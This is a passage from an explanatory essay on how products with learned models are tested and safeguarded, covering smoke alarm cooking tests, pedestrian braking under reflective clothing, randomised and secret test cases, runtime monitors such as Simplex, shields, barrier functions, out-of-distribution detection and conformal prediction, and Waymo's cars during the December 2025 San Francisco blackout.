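With the hood on, the overall figures fell to between 8 and 12 percent for every type. Mensch and colleagues concluded that the new alarms as a group were "not clearly superior" at ignoring cooking.

Judging by their radioactivity labels, two of the new models used ionization and the other two used scattered light. The four older models with a single sensor had the same mix, so their average makes a fairer comparison. Across all ten dishes, those older models sounded in 28 percent of cases and the new ones in 31 percent. When hamburgers were broiled, both groups sounded in 46 percent of cases. When a hamburger was fried, the older models sounded in 42 percent and the new ones in 71 percent. The frying comparison is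 fair because both groups were exposed to the same six pans of meat, but six pans is a small sample.

Frying a hamburger also produces different smoke from broiling one, so an alarm that stays silent in a lot of broiling smoke can still go off in a little frying smoke. The UL standard requires an alarm to stay silent until smoke blocks more than 1.5 percent of the light per foot. Frying set off the new alarms at an average of only 0.5 percent per foot. The air then held 0.8 milligrams of smoke per cubic metre, about a quarter of the 3.0 milligrams it took for broiling to set them off.

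The new alarms sounded in almost half the broiling runs, even though they had passed a test based on that dish. This doesn't mean they would fail the official test, because the mock kitchen was much smaller than the room in the standard, and the alarms hung about six feet from the cooktop, while the official test puts them ten feet from the oven. Distance had a large effect. Two extra alarms of one older model, hung closer to the stove, sounded in 83 and 93 percent of runs with the hood off, compared with 32 percent for the same model in the main row.

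The new alarms also had to pass two fire tests that the older ones did not, one with flaming polyurethane foam and one with smouldering foam. A manufacturer might make an alarm more sensitive to pass these, and it would then also react to more cooking. An earlier NIST study concluded that probably no older model could pass all the new tests. The older photoelectric alarms may therefore have been quiet during cooking partly because they would respond too slowly to some fires. Mensch and colleagues lit no fires, so their results can't show which alarms are safer overall. They think the hamburger test provides a baseline that stops the more sensitive alarms from being worse than the old ones. To check that, they would have needed alarms designed for the new fire tests but not for the hamburger test.

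The study shows that passing the broiling test did not make these four models quieter than older ones across ten dishes in a small kitchen. This is not evidence that the makers tuned their alarms to broiling hamburgers and neglected other food, because the fire tests could have had the same effect. There is also no sign that the alarms contained learned models. The result still matters for products that do, because an engineer can tune a model to suit one test much as they can adjust a simple threshold.

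### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

Automatic braking for pedestrians is closer to the heater's occupancy model because the car has to recognise a person, usually from a camera image. The insurers' institute IIHS rates these systems using dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested the braking with dummies in different clothes.

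Researchers drove three small 2023 SUVs towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour in the dark. The dummy wore black, white, a highly reflective running jacket over black, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crosswalk was unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux. The US government recommends 20 lux. The cars used low beams, except in a few trials with the dummy in black.

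The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of its trials and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent. The Subaru Forester hit it once in 53 trials, after slowing by more than 80 percent. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each combination, including these:

| Dummy's clothing | CR-V, unlit | CR-V, 20 lux | CX-5, unlit | CX-5, 20 lux |
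|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 39% | 30% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 62% | 38% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Darkness explains some of these failures. On an unlit crosswalk with its low beams on, the CR-V didn't slow even for a dummy in black, which is close to the standard test outfit. The Mazda's results under 20 lux isolate the effect of clothing better. The car cut its speed by 84 percent for a dummy in black, but didn't slow when the same kind of clothes had reflective strips. Strips on the joints help human drivers because people quickly recognise how a walking body moves. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may have registered separate segments instead of a whole person. They add that road workers wear their strips on bright fabric, which might not cause the same problem.

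The researchers tested only three cars, and most of the trials used clothing or lighting they had chosen because its effect was unknown. The collision rates of 84 and 88 percent are therefore not estimates of how often these cars would hit people on real roads.

In the institute's earlier night-time ratings, the Forester had earned the top grade, "superior", and the CR-V the next one down, "advanced". The CX-5 had no night-time rating. The ratings put the two cars in the right order but gave little indication that the Forester would avoid almost every collision when the dummy wore unfamiliar clothing and the CR-V would avoid few. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies "may encourage narrow design", and they want testers to vary the clothing. They didn't examine the software, so they can't say whether Honda or Mazda had tuned it to the dummy. The Forester's results show that a car can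 do well both on the standard test and in conditions the test doesn't cover.

The American motoring organisation AAA ran a similar experiment with four other cars. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), engineers repeated a 2019 night-time test on recent versions of the same models, using low beams and no street lighting. They then dressed the dummy in the fluorescent, reflective shirt and trousers that US road workers and emergency crews wear.

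| Night runs in which the car avoided the dummy | 2019 test, ordinary clothes | 2025 test, ordinary clothes | 2025 test, high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 0 of 16 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The total hardly changed when the dummy wore high-visibility clothes, but the Accord, which had braked in three of five runs with ordinary clothes, did not respond in any of the five high-visibility runs. If clothing made no difference, there would still be about a 1 in 12 chance that all three braking runs were ones with ordinary clothes, so the Accord's results alone are weak evidence. They are more convincing alongside those of the CR-V, another Honda, which never slowed when the dummy wore the reflective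 jacket or the strips.

Some failures came in conditions most people would consider easy. The Tesla did worse in daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, than it had at night. It warned the driver in all five daylight runs but never applied its emergency brakes. It hit the dummy twice, at about 16 miles per hour, and avoided it the other three times only because the car slows when the driver lifts off the accelerator.

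Crash records are consistent with the older track results. IIHS reports that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Almost three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness, according to Kidd and Spivey, so the average benefit is a poor measure of how well the systems work in the most dangerous conditions. IIHS introduced its pedestrian rating in 2019 and added night-time trials later. Its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* describes research in which eight small SUVs went through the standard test in full darkness, once with high beams and once with low. AAA's results for newer cars suggest that makers have since improved performance in the dark, though not equally.

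### Carmakers and a harder test

The best support for testing comes from the institute's tests of how well cars avoid hitting other vehicles. The original test ran at only 12 and 25 miles per hour, and by the end of 2022, every vehicle tested was earning the top rating. According to IIHS (2024), automatic braking prevents as many as half of all front-to-rear crashes, and crash data indicate that it also works at higher speeds than those tested. However, the systems were less effective at preventing crashes with motorcycles and larger trucks.

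In April 2024 the institute published the first results of a harder test, which runs at 31, 37 and 43 miles per hour and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer to the original car target. Of the first ten small SUVs tested, one earned a "good" rating, two were "acceptable", three "marginal" and four "poor". Even the marginal SUVs did better than the old test required for its top rating.

Ten months later, IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reported that 22 of the next 30 vehicles had earned good or acceptable ratings, which the institute called rapid progress by manufacturers. The share had risen from 30 to 73 percent, but the two groups of cars were very different. The first ten were all small SUVs, while the 30 included models from BMW, Genesis, Lexus and Mercedes-Benz. Only the Forester appears in both lists, and it was rated good both times, so the results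 don't show any particular model getting better. Fourteen of the 22 ratings also cover cars from the 2024 model year or earlier, and the Jeep Wagoneer's goes back to 2023. Engineers had probably finished most of the work on those cars before the first results came out. Some of the rise must therefore come from which cars the institute tested.

Work vehicles offer a rough comparison because IIHS had not given them these ratings before. IIHS (2026) put 11 cargo vans and heavy pickups through the same tests as passenger cars. Only two earned good or acceptable ratings for avoiding other vehicles, and five did for avoiding pedestrians. Two of the vans had no automatic braking, but even excluding them, only two of the remaining nine vehicles earned good or acceptable ratings for avoiding other vehicles. Several of the companies also make passenger cars, so they had access to better technology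 but had not put it in their vans.

We would expect this if ratings push makers to improve. But vans and heavy pickups also have different buyers, and many of the government standards for passenger vehicles don't apply to them. Their shape also causes problems. The Ford F-350 and Ram 3500 pickups had more trouble with a child dummy in daylight than with an adult at night. In some runs, the system detected the child dummy at a distance and then lost it as the vehicle approached, possibly because the sensors sit near the mirror, behind a tall front end.

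Ratings are also stricter than the industry's other commitments. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a braking system qualified under a voluntary 2016 pledge if it cut the car's speed by 10 miles per hour in one of two low-speed tests. A much stricter US regulation is due to take effect in 2029, but the regulator is seeking to postpone it until 2031.

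Even if carmakers improved their brakes only to earn a better rating, a car that stops for a test motorcycle at 37 miles per hour is safer than one that doesn't, provided it also stops for real motorcycles. Crash records could eventually confirm the benefit. Cars running into the back of motorcycles kill more than 200 riders a year in the United States. That is too few deaths to compare car models, so researchers would probably have to count injuries or insurance claims instead.

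### Telling improvement from tuning

A testing body can get an answer sooner by keeping some cases back. Let *P* be the percentage of published cases that cars pass, and *H* the percentage of hidden cases, before (1) and after (2) the makers respond to a new test. The share of the improvement that carries over is

(*H*₂ − *H*₁) / (*P*₂ − *P*₁).

Suppose cars' scores on the published cases improve from 40 to 90 percent. If their scores on the hidden cases rise from 35 to 80 percent, nine-tenths of the improvement carries over. If those scores rise only to 45 percent, one-fifth carries over and the other four-fifths is tuning to the published cases.

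AAA's high-visibility clothing can serve as a hidden test case, though AAA didn't intend it as one. AAA didn't use it in 2019, but cars that missed every dummy in ordinary clothes would probably have missed dummies in high-visibility clothes too. On that assumption, the four models together improved by 60 percentage points with dummies in ordinary clothes and 65 with dummies in high-visibility clothes, so the whole improvement carried over. The Accord improved by 40 points with ordinary clothes but not at all with high-visibility clothes. These figures are very rough because there were only five runs per car.

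#### Changing the test

IIHS replaced its old test once every car was passing it. The first results on a new test are especially informative because makers have had the least time to adapt. But when cars that all earned top marks at 25 miles per hour do badly at 43, the most likely reason is that the new test is harder. Changing only the colour of the dummy's shirt would be a better way to check whether makers had tuned their cars to the old test.

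#### Choosing cases at random

Euro NCAP adopted a version of this in January 2026. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that systems optimised for narrow test conditions can score highly and still perform worse under small, realistic variations. In the scenario where the car ahead brakes, Euro NCAP used to test four cases and now covers eleven combinations of speed and seven points of impact.

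Testing every combination on a track would take too long, so the manufacturer predicts how its car will perform and the laboratory checks a random selection. In some checks, the laboratory also adds a randomly chosen complication, such as a different following distance. If the car then does worse than predicted, it fails that complication.

Random checks are good at exposing narrow tuning. If a car fails in a tenth of the published range, ten random checks have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9^10). Like any small test, ten checks will almost never find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

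The incentives are also modest. Palao and colleagues put about 80 percent of the score on the standard range of conditions, 10 percent on a harder range and 10 percent on the added complications. A manufacturer could ignore the complications and still score well. Manufacturers also know the possible complications in advance, because Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists them, including a pedestrian who crosses at 8 kilometres per hour. An early draft of the scheme included reflective clothing as a possible variation, but the published conditions for frontal collisions have headings only for speed, starting position, clutter, obstruction and glare.

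#### Keeping cases secret

Secret test cases can include conditions that no maker has prepared for, so they come closest to measuring how a product will cope with the unexpected. But a company that loses a rating because of one will want to know what happened, and other laboratories can't repeat a test they haven't seen. Once makers learn about a case, they can prepare for it. To address these problems, a testing body could finalize the secret cases before it tests any products, publish them with the results, and write new ones for the following year. Makers would then learn what to fix, and the old cases could join the published test.

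NIST has already done much of the work for smoke alarms, with recipes for nine dishes besides broiling hamburgers. If a laboratory chose three of the nine at random for each new model, the model would have a one-in-three chance of being tested with the frying hamburger, and its maker would need to design for all nine. The laboratory would still have to run the fire tests on the same model.

A heater standard could combine published and secret test cases. The maker would predict how reliably its occupancy model detects a sleeper for each duvet thickness and room temperature, and the laboratory would check a random selection. The laboratory could also keep a few cases secret, such as an electric blanket or a dog asleep on the bed, until it had the maker's predictions.

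## How a safety envelope works and what it assumes

Some homes will have conditions that laboratory tests didn't cover, however well the tests were chosen. Designers add a safety envelope to protect people in those conditions. It can be as simple as a strip of metal or as complex as a controller that solves an optimisation problem many times a second, but every version relies on earlier measurements or assumptions about the product.

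### Fixed cut-offs

A bimetallic switch contains a strip of two bonded metals that expand by different amounts as they warm. This bends the strip, which snaps open at a set temperature and breaks the circuit. A thermal fuse contains a material that melts at its rated temperature and permanently disconnects the heater. Some heaters use a ceramic element whose resistance rises steeply when it gets hot, so it draws less power without needing a switch. None of these parts contains software, so an error in the occupancy model cannot change the temperature at which they act.

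They can only switch the heater off or turn it down, though, which is no help to someone in a freezing room.

### Simplex

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller, which may be a learned model, normally gives the commands. A monitor tracks how close the product is to a dangerous state and switches to a simple controller before the product reaches it, so the product can keep running. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but not the complex one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and install updates safely.

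American F-16 fighter jets carry a system of this kind, though it monitors a human pilot's flying instead of a learned model's. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes how a student pilot passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

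The system predicts the path the jet would take if it started to pull up now, and acts when that path would come too close to the terrain on a stored map. An altitude limit alone would not be enough, because a jet needs more room to pull out of a fast dive than a slow one. The tutorial gives a similar example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but a crash is certain. With brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it would need about 125 metres to stop, or about 250 on a wet road that halved the braking. A state is safe only if the backup can still succeed from it, so which states are safe depends on how strong the backup is.

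The designers of the F-16 system ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, much as people unplug smoke alarms that go off during cooking. The system also stays inactive when something it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation signal could otherwise make the jet roll upside down and pull into the ground. Staying inactive makes sense with a pilot on board, but a heater in an empty room needs the opposite rule, with the power cut if the monitor loses its sensor.

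Designers also have to decide when the complex controller gets control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the traditional design it never does, and presents a version that can return control and retrain the complex controller. The paper applies this version to a small rover avoiding obstacles and to an artificial pancreas. If the heater stayed on its backup forever, one odd reading would permanently disable the occupancy model. But returning control as soon as the danger passes can make the product switch rapidly between controllers, which wears out its parts.

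The simple backup controller has to be safe in every state in which it might take over, and *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) points out that such a controller can be difficult to create. The paper proposes a design that still works when the backup is wrong. Before each command, the monitor checks a plan made up of that command and the backup's proposed route to safety. If the plan fails the check, the product follows the last plan that passed. Engineers don't have to trust the backup under this design, but they do have to trust the predictions used to check each plan.

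The simple controller often just stops the product. Stopping is easy to verify, but it isn't always safe, as when robotaxis halted in San Francisco's intersections.

### Shields

A shield checks each action the model proposes and blocks only the dangerous ones. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described the method for learned controllers in 2018. To build a shield, engineers write down a safety rule and a simplified model of the product's surroundings. From these, a program works out in advance which actions are safe in each state.

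Suppose the heater has three settings (full power, half power and off) and the model selects one every ten seconds. In that time the surface warms by at most 5 °C on full power and 2.5 °C on half. To stay within 90 °C, the shield allows full power up to 85 °C, half power up to 87.5 °C and only "off" above that. If the model selects full power at 86 °C, the shield can substitute half power, whereas Simplex would take control away from the model altogether.

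The program has to look more than one step ahead, because an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state where every possible action breaks one. Engineers can also use a shield during training, so that the model learns by trial and error without taking dangerous actions.

A shield can enforce only rules about things the product can measure, such as "Keep the surface below 90 °C." The rule "Never switch off while someone is in a freezing room" requires the heater to detect whether someone is there, which the occupancy model did incorrectly.

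### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) of the product's state *x* that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. If *T* is the heater's surface temperature, they could use *h* = 90 − *T*. The controller must keep *h* at or above zero, and it does so by obeying a rule about how fast *h* changes:

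d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive number that the designers choose. The rule lets *h* fall quickly while it is large, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. If the rule always holds, *h* can never fall below *h*(0)*e*^(−α*t*), which is always positive for a heater that starts below 90 °C.

With α = 0.02 per second, the surface may warm by up to 1 °C per second at 40 °C, 0.5 at 65 °C, 0.2 at 80 °C and not at all at 90 °C. A heater that warms the surface by 0.5 °C per second at full power could therefore run at full power up to 65 °C, but at only 40 percent power at 80 °C. At each moment, a small optimisation program finds the command closest to the model's output that still obeys the rule.

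In every safe state, at least one command within the heater's power must satisfy the rule. Suppose the element stores enough heat to warm the surface by another 4 °C after the power goes off. At 89 °C, no command could then keep the surface below 90 °C, so the engineers would have to include the stored heat in *h*. For the car approaching the wall, a suitable function is *h* = 2*ad* − *v*², where *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *a* the strongest possible braking. Finding such a function is the main difficulty with complex products, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*.

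All four designs depend on the same five things, though in different ways:

| What must be true | Fixed cut-off | Simplex | Shield | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate sensing | The switch sits at the hottest point | Readings show how near the limit is | Readings identify the current state | Readings give the true value of *h* |
| Known behaviour | Engineers know the fastest possible rise | Engineers can predict the path under the backup | Engineers know every result an action can have | The equations are right, within known errors |
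| Limited delay | The switch trips before too much heat builds up | The switch to the backup comes while it can still succeed | A fresh reading arrives before each action | Commands keep pace with changes in *h* |
| Enough power to act | The contacts can break the full current | The backup can turn back from any state where it takes over | Every safe state has at least one allowed action | Some available command always obeys the rule |
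| A safe fallback | Being off does no harm | The backup does no harm of its own | The substitute action is safe until the next decision | A backup exists in case no command obeys the rule |

### A blanket over the heater

Until now the heater's thermal switch has been treated as if it responded instantly. Suppose that a sensor inside the casing measures the surface temperature with a delay, and a circuit cuts the power when the reading gets too high. In the maker's tests, the surface never warms by more than 0.5 °C per second and the reading is never more than 10 seconds old. The surface can therefore be up to 5 °C hotter than the reading. To stay within the 90 °C limit, the maker cuts the power at a reading of 85 °C:

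85 + 0.5 × 10 = 90 °C.

One night a blanket slides off the bed and covers the heater. It traps heat, so the surface warms by 1.2 °C per second. It also blocks the air that carries heat to the sensor, which increases the delay to 30 seconds. By the time the reading reaches 85 °C, the surface is at

85 + 1.2 × 30 = 121 °C.

The surface is 31 °C over the limit, although no part is broken and the circuit cut the power at the reading it was designed for. The maker could allow for the blanket by cutting the power at a reading of 54 °C (90 − 36). But in ordinary use the surface would then reach at most 59 °C, and the heater might not warm a cold room.

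A more sophisticated controller would do little better with the same readings. The barrier function described above would keep the heater on full power until the reading reached 65 °C, by which time the surface would be at 101 °C. It would then reduce the power steadily, but the surface would still peak at about 113 °C.

A second sensor of the same type beside the first would not help either, because both would report the same delayed temperature and their agreement would look reassuring. A check on how fast the readings rise would catch a blanket that covered the heater from the start, because the readings would rise by 1.2 °C per second from the beginning. But if the blanket fell on a heater already at 80 °C, the reading could stay at 80 °C for 30 seconds while the surface rose to 116 °C.

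A bimetallic switch pressed against the hottest part of the surface would have detected the overheating, because it depends on neither the airflow nor the slow sensor. Suppose it opens at 86 °C and lags behind the surface by at most three seconds, even under a blanket. At a warming rate of 1.2 °C per second, the surface would then reach at most 89.6 °C (86 + 1.2 × 3). The maker would also have to lower the ordinary cut-off to a reading of 80 °C, so that the surface normally stops warming at 85 °C and doesn't trip the extra switch. A covering that made the surface warm by more than about 1.3 °C per second could still take it past 90 °C.

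*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a Simplex layer because design work cannot guarantee that a system will meet only situations its designers anticipated. But its proposal uses tests to set the thresholds at which the layer acts. The heater's two figures, 0.5 °C per second and 10 seconds, also came from tests, none of which included a blanket. Engineers can add a margin for error to their equations and design for the worst case within it, but someone has to choose that margin.

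Grover and colleagues describe how, in products that run large models, the model's weights compete with sensor data for shared memory, which can delay commands past their deadlines. Chips also slow down when they overheat, and the operating system can delay an urgent task. A safeguard that runs on the same chip as the model may therefore respond most slowly when the model is using the chip heavily.

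### Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs

A maker could add a monitor that detects when the model's input is unlike its training data and then switches to the fallback, instead of trying to anticipate blankets, duvets and everything else. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews a large number of methods. It distinguishes detectors that are part of the model, which are efficient, from separate ones that engineers add around it, which can be more independent. Most methods calculate a score for how unusual an input is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

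Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues built such a monitor for a simulated convoy of vehicles that read speed-limit signs (*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, 2025). For each new camera image, the monitor measures how far its colours are from those in the training images, separately for red, green and blue. It then draws many random samples from reference data and calculates the share that are at least as far from the training images as the new image is. If that share is 1 percent or less for any colour, the monitor treats the sign reading as unreliable, and the vehicle switches to a simpler cruise control.

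A cut-off that flags 1 percent of familiar images would also cause about 14 false alarms a day in each heater if the monitor checked one infrared image a minute. Changing the cut-off to reduce false alarms would make the monitor miss more dangers, as with the occupancy model's own threshold.

A worse problem is that a dangerous input may not look unusual. Suppose that in training images of empty rooms, the warmest spot is on average 0.5 °C warmer than the background, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. Whenever the model classifies a room as empty, the monitor calculates

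score = |warmest spot − 0.5| / 0.3

and raises an alarm above 3. A patch of sunlight 2 °C warmer than the background scores 5 and sets off the alarm, although it is harmless. A sleeper under a thick duvet, who shows up as a spot 0.8 °C warmer, scores only 1. To the infrared sensor, a well-covered sleeper looks like an empty bed, and the training data contain thousands of those.

Hodge and colleagues call this kind of mismatch a feature gap, in which two situations differ greatly in meaning but have almost the same measurable features. They consider detecting unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones an open problem for the whole field. More sensitive detectors exist, but they also tend to react to noise and to changes that don't matter. In the review's example, a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should work just as well under a black ceiling,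 yet a typical detector may raise an alarm because the colour is new.

Hodge and colleagues also criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. Some unfamiliar inputs are harmless, and danger can also come from familiar ones. They warn that even a 1 percent failure rate can lead to serious hazards. In the earlier example of a cold week, a million heaters made 50,000 dangerous errors a day. A monitor that caught 99 percent of them would still miss 500 a day, and the monitor in this example would catch almost none, because the sleepers score too low. Speed also matters, but Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long their detectors take to run.

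### Conformal prediction

Unlike a monitor's score, conformal prediction offers a guarantee about how often the model will be wrong. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method from the late 1990s. It adds a step to an existing model so that it outputs a set of possible answers instead of one. The set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. Statisticians call this probability the coverage.

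The heater's maker would start with 99 labelled readings not used in training. An engineer calculates how badly the right answer to each reading fits the model's output. This misfit is 1 minus the model's score for that answer, so if the model scores "empty" at 0.8 and "occupied" at 0.2, their misfits are 0.2 and 0.8. The engineer sorts the 99 misfits of the right answers and takes the 95th smallest as the limit. For a new reading, the set includes every answer whose misfit is within the limit. If the limit is 0.6, the set for the example above contains only "empty", and the heater switches off. If the limit is 0.85, the set contains both answers, and a heater designed to be cautious would keep running.

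If the new reading comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the misfit of its right answer is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th among them, which guarantees at least a 95 percent chance that it is within the limit. This holds for any model, though a bad model will produce larger and less useful sets. But the old and new readings must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. If the old readings come from mild weeks and the new one from a cold week, the new misfit may be much more likely to be among the largest, and the guarantee no longer holds.

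Even when the condition holds, the 95 percent is an average over all readings. Suppose the set never contains the right answer when someone is asleep under a duvet, and contains it 95 percent of the time otherwise. If one reading in 10,000 comes from someone asleep under a duvet, overall coverage is 94.99 percent. If a cold week raises that to one in 200, coverage falls to about 94.5 percent (0.995 × 95). An engineer who monitors only overall coverage would see a drop of about half a point, even though the set omits the right answer for every sleeper under a duvet.

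One experiment tested how well coverage holds when conditions change. In *From Sensors to Silicon*, Darvishi (2026) built a monitoring system for small devices that run their own models. It reads six groups of measurements, including sensor health, power, temperature and network traffic, to work out why a device is misbehaving. The five possible causes, such as a degraded sensor, a hardware fault or a cyberattack, can occur in any combination, which gives 32 possible diagnoses. The system uses conformal prediction to list the plausible ones and acts by itself only when an action is acceptable for all the diagnoses on that list.

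Darvishi deliberately caused faults on a test board and compared familiar conditions with several kinds of unfamiliar ones. These rows include the two hardest:

| Test condition | Exact diagnosis correct | Coverage (target 95%) | Average number of diagnoses listed | Successful repairs, when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 91.8% | 95.4% | 1.71 | 92.4% |
| New severity of fault | 89.7% | 95.1% | 1.96 | 90.8% |
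| A model the system had not monitored before | 86.8% | 94.6% | 2.42 | 87.6% |
| New combinations of faults | 85.9% | 94.4% | 2.61 | 86.7% |

With new combinations of faults, the accuracy of exact diagnoses fell by about six percentage points, but coverage fell by only one. The system listed more possible causes when it was less certain, as such a monitor should. Still, the share of lists that missed the true cause rose by about a fifth, from 4.6 to 5.6 percent.

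These shifts were fairly mild. The new combinations contained only kinds of fault that the system was already built to diagnose, so the experiment didn't test anything as unfamiliar as the duvet. Its coverage figures also apply only to fault diagnosis on one type of board, so they don't show how often a household product would harm someone.

The experiment offers better evidence for letting a monitor decline to act. When Darvishi set aside the 20 percent of cases with the greatest uncertainty, the error rate for exact diagnoses fell from 8.2 to 3.2 percent. In the repair tests, the system passed on about 10 percent of cases instead of attempting a repair. It also checked whether each repair had worked. Without that check, the share of repairs it wrongly counted as successful rose from 1.1 to 7.4 percent. A heater could similarly check that a cold room is getting warmer after it switches on.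 But during the night, it could pass a difficult case to a person only if the maker provided an alarm that someone would hear.

### When the model and its monitor fail together

Makers often justify a monitor by multiplying two small numbers. Suppose the occupancy model makes a dangerous error in one decision in 10,000, and the monitor misses 1 percent of the unfamiliar inputs in its own tests. Multiplying these gives one unnoticed error per million decisions, or ten a day across a million heaters that each make ten decisions a day. The correct formula is

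P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the model has failed).

The second factor can be far larger than 1 percent. If all the model's errors involve duvets and the monitor misses 90 percent of them, the heaters will make 900 unnoticed errors a day.

Training the model and the monitor on the same data makes this more likely. If the recordings contain no sleepers under thick duvets, the model never learns to recognise them, and the monitor never learns to distinguish them from empty beds. Hodge and colleagues note that a shortage of unusual examples limits what both can learn. A detector may then do well on the kinds of unusual input in its training data and badly on new ones. Mislabelled training data can also affect both. The review cites a comparison of 20 detection methods whose overall performance clearly declined, in ways that were hard to predict, when the training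 labels contained errors.

A detector that is part of the model shares the model's internal features. If those features do not capture a faint patch of warmth, the detector cannot detect it. A separate detector avoids this problem, but it may still use the same infrared image, and no software can recover a difference that the sensor did not record.

The nuclear industry has faced the same problem with ordinary software. *GURU* (2026) cites research on digital control systems in nuclear plants, where the main worry about shared failures is a fault present in every copy of the same software. The usual defence is to use different designs, but the experiment with 27 separately written programs showed that using different programmers does not ensure that the programs fail differently.

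A sensor that measures a different physical quantity gives better protection. A carbon dioxide sensor can detect a sleeper's breath however thick the duvet is, although an open window might prevent this. A pressure pad under the mattress would work with the window open but would miss someone asleep on the sofa. But a duvet that makes the infrared sensor fail doesn't affect the carbon dioxide sensor.

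Even different sensors can share a power supply, a clock, a processor or a software update. Darvishi assumes that the supervising processor, its time signal and its means of repair all keep working, and leaves failures of the supervisor to future work. A bimetallic switch needs none of these, so it remains useful even in a product with far more capable safeguards.

A maker can measure independence directly by collecting inputs that the model got wrong and counting how many the monitor flags. Testing the monitor on random odd pictures is not a substitute, because it could flag 99 percent of those pictures but only 5 of 50 of the model's recorded failures with sleepers under duvets. The monitor would then give those sleepers little protection.

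## What safety envelopes and fallbacks did in real emergencies

The bimetallic switch protects a heater using only parts inside that heater. Many connected products also rely on outside support, such as a server or a remote operator, which an emergency can cut off or overload for a whole fleet. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis and to Eight Sleep's heated beds in late 2025. A Cruise car had a different problem in 2023, when it stopped safely after a collision and then moved again. The two car cases apply to household devices only by analogy.

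### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops. A car could also request confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go, and it waited until the answer came. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker only sends advice, and the car drives itself.

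Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many of these were repeat stops by the same cars, though some officials and journalists took the total to mean that more than 1,500 cars had stalled. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says the total includes ordinary delays, such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle.

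City agencies described the consequences in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters going to a burning building and to the substation fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service.

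The agencies concede that they can't easily separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40 percent that day, and most had nothing to do with self-driving cars. But the count of 42 is probably too low, because city staff had more urgent work than writing reports about robotaxis.

Waymo's cars could cross dark signals, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The untested condition was hundreds of cars meeting dark signals during the same few hours. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages.

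Critics think Waymo should have foreseen the larger outage. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that "California loses power all the time." Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), saw an "operational management failure" and no sign of a software failure in the cars.

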